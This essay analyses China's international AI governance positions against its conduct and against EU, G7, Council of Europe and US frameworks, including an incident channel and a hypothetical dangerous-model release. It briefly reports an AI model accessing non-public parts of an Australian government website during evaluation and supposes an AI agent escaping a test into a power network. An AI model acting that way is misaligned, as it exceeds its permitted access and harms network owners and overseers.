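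They had not said who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what to do after an alert. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American company's AI agent escaped a test and got into a Chinese power company's network, Washington might know within hours that it was an accident, while Beijing would see only an intrusion from an American address. A quick call could prevent retaliation, but only if the American official knew to report such an event and the Chinese official had some reason to believe the explanation.

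In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during a training and evaluation exercise. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing, because the developer was American and the victim Australian. The channel also includes no other countries, so if a Chinese AI agent damaged Zambia's power grid, Zambia would depend on China to tell it directly. China has proposed crisis cooperation for the whole world, but has so far agreed to it only with the United States.

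### Does China say more in private?

China has taken a more practical step with Washington than at the UN, where it has never agreed to notify anyone of an AI accident. However, its published accounts of the talks are vaguer than its UN speeches. They mention "risks and benefits" but nothing as specific as Zhang Jun's reference to a pause button or the limits on AI agents in the 2026 chair's statement.

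Closed meetings may well go further, because officials can tell a rival in private about a weakness or an accident that they would never admit to the Security Council. But the September talks were part of a trade negotiation, led by a vice premier and a treasury secretary whose main business was tariffs. Bessent's agenda shows only what the Americans planned to raise, so it is unclear what the Chinese were ready to discuss. The public record is not enough to tell whether closed meetings go further, and an agreed list of reportable incidents would be better evidence than another joint statement.

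Experts can talk more freely than officials. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) says it has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. These are "Track 2" talks, in which people outside government, often former officials, test ideas that their governments can later adopt or ignore. Unlike the official dialogue, they have continued through two changes of American president. Brookings also hosted a discussion in October 2026 on practical ways to run the official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, has suggested that the governments start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information.

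Scientists have been more specific about extreme risk. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Yao, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and foreign colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton proposed red lines for AI. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people make weapons of mass destruction. No Chinese official has endorsed such a list at the UN or, according to published accounts, in the bilateral talks. The Beijing proposal shows that Chinese experts could help write one if the governments asked.

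### Claims and conduct

In the table, "done" means that China has taken the step, whether or not it works well. "Not visible" means that no public evidence shows China has taken it.

| What China has said abroad | Matching conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should act against false information from AI | Binding rules on content and, since September 2025, on labels | Done, along with political censorship |
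| AI technology should be open to developing countries | Many open-weight models, with reports of possible limits | Done so far |
| AI must stay under human control | A principle in Framework 2.0, which developers may ignore | Partly done |
| Developers should test AI throughout its life | Required tests of content before registration; few published tests for dangerous capabilities | Partly done |
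| AI must not help terrorists | Guidance on weapons knowledge, but weak safeguards in the DeepSeek model tested in 2025 | Partly done |
| Countries should cooperate in an AI emergency | A channel agreed with the United States, without public thresholds or staffing | Partly done |
| AI agents need firm limits on what they may decide | An initiative on global governance of agents | Partly done |
| Leading companies should deploy frontier models safely | No published frontier safety policy from a Chinese company as of December 2025 | Not visible |
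| People must be able to press a pause button | No public procedure for halting a dangerous frontier model | Not visible |

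## How China's position compares with Western frameworks

Western governments differ on frontier AI. The European Union has binding rules for companies that develop the most capable models, while the United States relies mainly on voluntary promises and rejects global governance. Many Western governments also sign non-binding declarations at international AI summits. On several questions, including whether the UN should have a role, the EU is closer to China than to the United States.

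### The AI summits and China's signatures

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named problems of control as one possible cause. China's own General Assembly resolution, eight months later, contains no warning as strong.

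The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a more specific ministerial statement, in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on defining when a model's risks become severe. It gave examples such as helping to make chemical weapons or evading human oversight. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement. Four months later, also in Seoul, it declined to endorse the more detailed text on military AI.

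The French hosts of the 2025 summit replaced "safety" in its title with "action". Chesterman writes that many attendees thought the summit was closer to an AI trade show than a forum on managing AI. China signed the Paris declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi in February 2026, China and the United States both endorsed a declaration that was mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

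China signed the joint statements at the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi AI summits. Over those years the summits focused less on danger and more on access, which brought them closer to China's own diplomacy. China's signature at Bletchley is therefore better evidence of concern about extreme risk than its two later signatures.

### The Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe convention

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and published a code of conduct for developers that October. Under the code, companies should test advanced models before release, watch for misuse afterwards and publish what their models can and cannot do. The dangers it lists include cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The code is voluntary, but since 2025 companies have been able to answer a questionnaire about how they follow it, and the OECD publishes the answers. More than 50 countries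 support the process through a "Friends Group", which China has not joined.

G7 leaders seem to have lost interest in the process. Governments updated the questionnaire in May 2026, but the texts leaders issued at their summit in Évian, France, a month later do not mention the process, according to Tanner and colleagues. The leaders were more concerned with access to American models and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced ones, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

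The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI. Governments that join must assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, consider banning uses that violate human rights, and set up independent bodies to oversee compliance. The preamble opposes "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship practices", a subject that Chinese officials avoid at the UN.

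The treaty has large gaps, however. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available, and governments need not apply it to AI that protects national security. Each government also decides how to apply it to companies.

The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, including the United States, which signed under President Biden. A Council of Europe leaflet counts all G7 members as signatories, although France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU's signature. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, which needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three by Council of Europe members. China did not help draft the treaty and could join only by invitation, with the agreement of every existing party.

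### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the strictest Western law on frontier AI. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass that level. It must also:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
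- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and cyberattack

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code covers loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. No Chinese company was among the first signatories.

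The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, including Chinese ones. A Chinese developer that wants European customers is therefore subject to a foreign regulator with power over its frontier models. China has never proposed such an arrangement at the UN. The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as software for choosing job applicants, by 16 months, but it has not postponed the duties for the most capable models.

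### American policy since 2025

At the Security Council in September 2025, White House official Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. He seemed to object even to voluntary agreements, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Donald Trump's first administration, by contrast, endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020.

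The US administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and makes countering Chinese influence in international bodies a policy aim. Staying away from those bodies seems a poor way to counter that influence, and CSIS thinks China appears ready to fill the gap left by the US.

The United States prefers to choose its partners. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the EU, Chile and Kazakhstan.

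At the second Pax Silica summit, 35 governments signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They support "pro-innovation regulation" and plan to explore jointly exporting their "AI stack", the chips, data centres, networks and models that AI services need. The statement does not mention human rights or require anyone to test a model.

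In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release, and rules out compulsory licences. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest.

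The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised it as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them. In December the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Some American states go further. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents.

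### China's position beside the others

| Framework | Who takes part | What comes first | Legal force | Human rights | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's proposals | All UN members; WAICO for states that join | Development and access | Voluntary abroad; binding content rules at home | Mentioned, with room for national differences | Nobody outside each country |
| AI summits | Countries the host invites | Extreme risk in 2023; benefits and access by 2026 | Voluntary | Mentioned | Nobody |
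| Hiroshima process | G7 and its supporters | Dangerous abilities and misuse | Voluntary | Companies should respect them | Companies report on themselves |
| Council of Europe convention | States that drafted it or receive an invitation | Rights and democracy | Binding once in force | Central | National watchdogs; reports to other parties |
| EU AI Act | EU members write it; companies offering AI there obey it | Safety and rights | Binding | Central | European Commission and national authorities |
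| US federal policy | Partners Washington chooses | Growth, security and competition with China | Mostly voluntary | Rarely mentioned | Auditors that companies hire |

China and the United States both put growth first, but both now also ask developers to be careful. The White House accord asks leading companies for much the same care as the chair's statement did in Shanghai two months earlier. The accord is more practical because it specifies who inside a company should check the controls and who should hear about problems. The Chinese statement is broader and also covers cooperation between governments.

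Neither government has offered to accept binding international limits on its frontier models. The EU has not really done so either, because the AI Act is its own law and the Council of Europe convention says little about extreme risk. The main difference is in domestic law, where the EU requires developers to test for dangerous abilities, while China's binding rules mostly cover content.

China wants each country to regulate AI according to its own conditions, whereas governments that join the Council of Europe convention accept common standards on how they treat their own citizens. The United States is closer to China on sovereignty, because it also rejects outside rules for its AI industry.

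The sharpest disagreement is over chips. China condemns export controls as a barrier to development, while Pax Silica aims to build supply chains among trusted countries. But even America's partners cannot be sure of getting its best AI models. The US government put a hold on releasing Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026, and Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about future access. The hold strengthens China's argument that downloadable models are the safer choice for developing countries, as long as Beijing does not restrict its own models.

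Companies have considerable power under all these frameworks. Chesterman points out that a few of them decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. The US government largely accepts this. The EU regulates the companies, although it consulted them on the code of practice. Chinese officials talk as if governments were in charge, but the government has mostly left testing for dangerous abilities to developers and research laboratories.

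Only the EU has a regulator with a clear legal power to test a foreign company's frontier model. The White House accord depends on auditors whom the companies choose and pay. Financial auditors are generally chosen and paid in the same way, but companies face legal penalties for publishing false accounts, and the accord has no equivalent penalties.

### A worked case: a dangerous model days before release

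Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a new model in a week, and in the final tests the model breaks into realistic copies of corporate networks without human help.

If the company plans to offer the model in the EU and its training passed the Act's threshold, the European Commission should already know that the model exists. The company must assess and reduce the risk of cyberattacks. The Act is generally more lenient towards open models, but not towards those with systemic risk. A company that signed the code of practice must normally also give the Commission a report on the model's risks by the time of release.

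However, no EU official has to approve the release. The Commission can demand a withdrawal later, but by then other people will have copies. Before the release, its main influence is the threat of a fine.

In the United States, neither the June order nor the September accord obliges the company to tell the government, though it could offer officials early access. If it had signed the accord, its internal team, auditor and board committee should hear of the result, and the board could stop the release. The hold on Fable 5 suggests that the federal government might step in anyway. California's SB 53 would require a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time of release, but it gives the state no power to block the model.

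A Chinese company that kept quiet about a bad test result would break no published rule on frontier AI. Chinese officials could probably stop the model's release with a phone call, since few Chinese companies would defy a ministry, but the officials would first have to know about the danger. China could then warn the United States through the two countries' new incident channel, if it counted the test result as an incident.

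Companies choose whether to follow the voluntary frameworks. Under the Hiroshima code, a company should reduce a model's risks before release and publish its capabilities. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including China's Z.ai, promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Z.ai would therefore break a public promise if it released such a model, but nobody could enforce that promise.

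If the Council of Europe convention were in force, governments would have to consider banning certain uses of AI, but the convention has no procedure for stopping a release. Under the convention, parties should share information about risks that arise in research.

No framework would give Zambia, which has few evaluators, a right to a warning. Chinese training courses could not produce experts in a week, and WAICO could not demand information from the developer. The convention encourages its parties to help other countries, but only with following its terms or joining it. The American order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws, which would help Zambia only if the fixes reached it. Kenya would be slightly better placed because it belongs to a network of government AI safety institutes that grew out of the summits, and another member might warn it.

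European law might be Zambia's best protection. An open-weight model is the same file everywhere, so if fear of a fine led the company to fix or withhold it, Zambians would benefit as much as Germans. But Zambians had no say in that law and cannot rely on it. In that week Zambia would mainly need a list of the flaws the model exploits and engineers to fix them. China and the United States could each provide both, but neither has promised to.

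### Universal membership, sovereignty and capacity

The best argument for making rules at the UN is that AI crosses borders. A criminal can download a dangerous model in a country outside groups such as the G7, and that country's government is more likely to enforce rules it helped to write. Western governments reply that the UN is slow and that few of its members can evaluate a frontier model. UN members took nearly a year to agree on the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, whereas the G7 wrote the Hiroshima code in about five months.

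The Hiroshima code is voluntary, which weakens the argument about speed. Binding rules are slow to make, even among rich countries with plenty of experts. The EU took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law, and then postponed part of it.

Concern about expertise is a better reason to be cautious about the UN. CSIS found that many Western states wanted independent experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries stressed the right of states to shape the Panel. They reached a reasonable compromise in which governments appoint the experts and the experts write the findings. After an accident, a few countries with frontier developers should probably talk to each other first, because they know the systems and can act within hours. They could then warn everyone else.

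Sovereignty appeals to countries that have had to follow rules written elsewhere. The hold on Fable 5 gives them a new reason to worry about decisions made in Washington. But a person whose government uses AI to watch or silence them gains nothing from that government's sovereignty. This objection seems decisive on surveillance, but it matters less for loss of control, where a state and its citizens mostly want the same protection.

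Western texts also protect people less than they appear to. The AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both exempt national security, which governments often cite to justify surveillance.

Governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultation before the Geneva dialogue. They had a good case, because a safety law achieves little in a country with nobody to apply it. The case for putting safety first is that AI can harm a country that has not yet adopted it. The model in the worked case could shut down a Zambian power company even if nobody in Zambia used AI. Training evaluators and emergency teams would serve both aims, but neither China nor the United States has made such training the centre of its offer. The first grants planned under Pax Silica, worth $1 million to $50 million each, are for a system to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals, starting with Panama's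 ports and customs.

### Is China's model state-centred?

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) argues that China uses AI governance to entrench state control and wants other countries to adopt the same approach. Basu points to China's exports of facial recognition systems and its long record of internet censorship.

Within China the charge is well supported, above all by the binding rules on political content.

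The evidence is weaker abroad. Basu warns that a Chinese language model might censor material on topics such as the right to protest in any country where people use it. But users can change an open-weight model, and in early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to remove political censorship. A ministry with no engineers would probably use a model unmodified, so the warning applies most to the countries China says it wants to help.

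Basu notes that democracies such as India and Indonesia also block content or shut down the internet, mostly for domestic reasons. China's diplomacy did not cause these practices, though it may make them more respectable.

The US government also sometimes asserts its power over AI companies. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. But an American company that loses its contract can still criticise the government in public, which would be far riskier for a Chinese company.

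In July 2026, 29 states, most of them developing countries, signed the treaty of WAICO, the new institution that China proposed. Basu's claim two months earlier that developing countries had not backed it is therefore out of date. But Basu also expected developing countries to work with several powers without accepting any one ideology, and that still looks right. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed WAICO's treaty in July. Georgia has signed both WAICO's treaty and the Council of Europe convention.

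### Do Western clubs exclude the people affected?

China has warned that AI governance could become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", according to CSIS. The phrase is exaggerated as a description of who attends Western meetings. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration, and India hosted the 2026 summit. France included Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya in the discussions at Évian. Five Latin American countries took part in drafting the Council of Europe convention.

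The charge is much fairer when it comes to decisions. Guests at a G7 summit have no vote, and rich countries would probably decide who counts as a "trusted partner". No African country has signed the Council of Europe convention, and Uruguay is the only Latin American signatory. African governments also had no vote on the EU's AI Act, although it may affect which models their citizens can use.

Western experts can be careless about this too. Ten of WAICO's first 29 signatories were African, yet according to Tanner and colleagues, speakers at a July 2026 meeting on AI cooperation described it as an exercise in "optics" with few African participants. The speakers' criticism that WAICO offered no clear commitments was stronger.

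### Where the positions overlap

China and the EU argue about human rights, but they agree on several points of AI governance. Both signed the Paris declaration, and China and many EU governments voted for the Scientific Panel. Both legally require labels on some AI-generated content and have official texts that treat loss of control as a risk. At the Geneva dialogue, the EU called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, while the American delegate emphasised adoption and growth. The EU and China both believe that governments should regulate AI companies and that the UN has a useful role.

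The EU is much closer to Washington on human rights and supply chains. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and that November it opposed Russia's UN draft on AI.

However, China and the United States are similar as exporters of AI. "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said in New Delhi, according to Basu. Chinese officials are less blunt, but their AI+ programme also encourages other countries to adopt AI, often from Chinese suppliers. Kratsios has offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure, much as Malaysia's "sovereign" system is built on Chinese chips.

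All three also have reason to stop AI systems from breaking into computers. The EU's code of practice covers cyberattacks, the White House accord asks companies to prevent unintended hacking, and the Chinese chair's statement calls for firm limits on what AI agents may do. Participants in the July meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models and the reporting of AI risks to the financial system.
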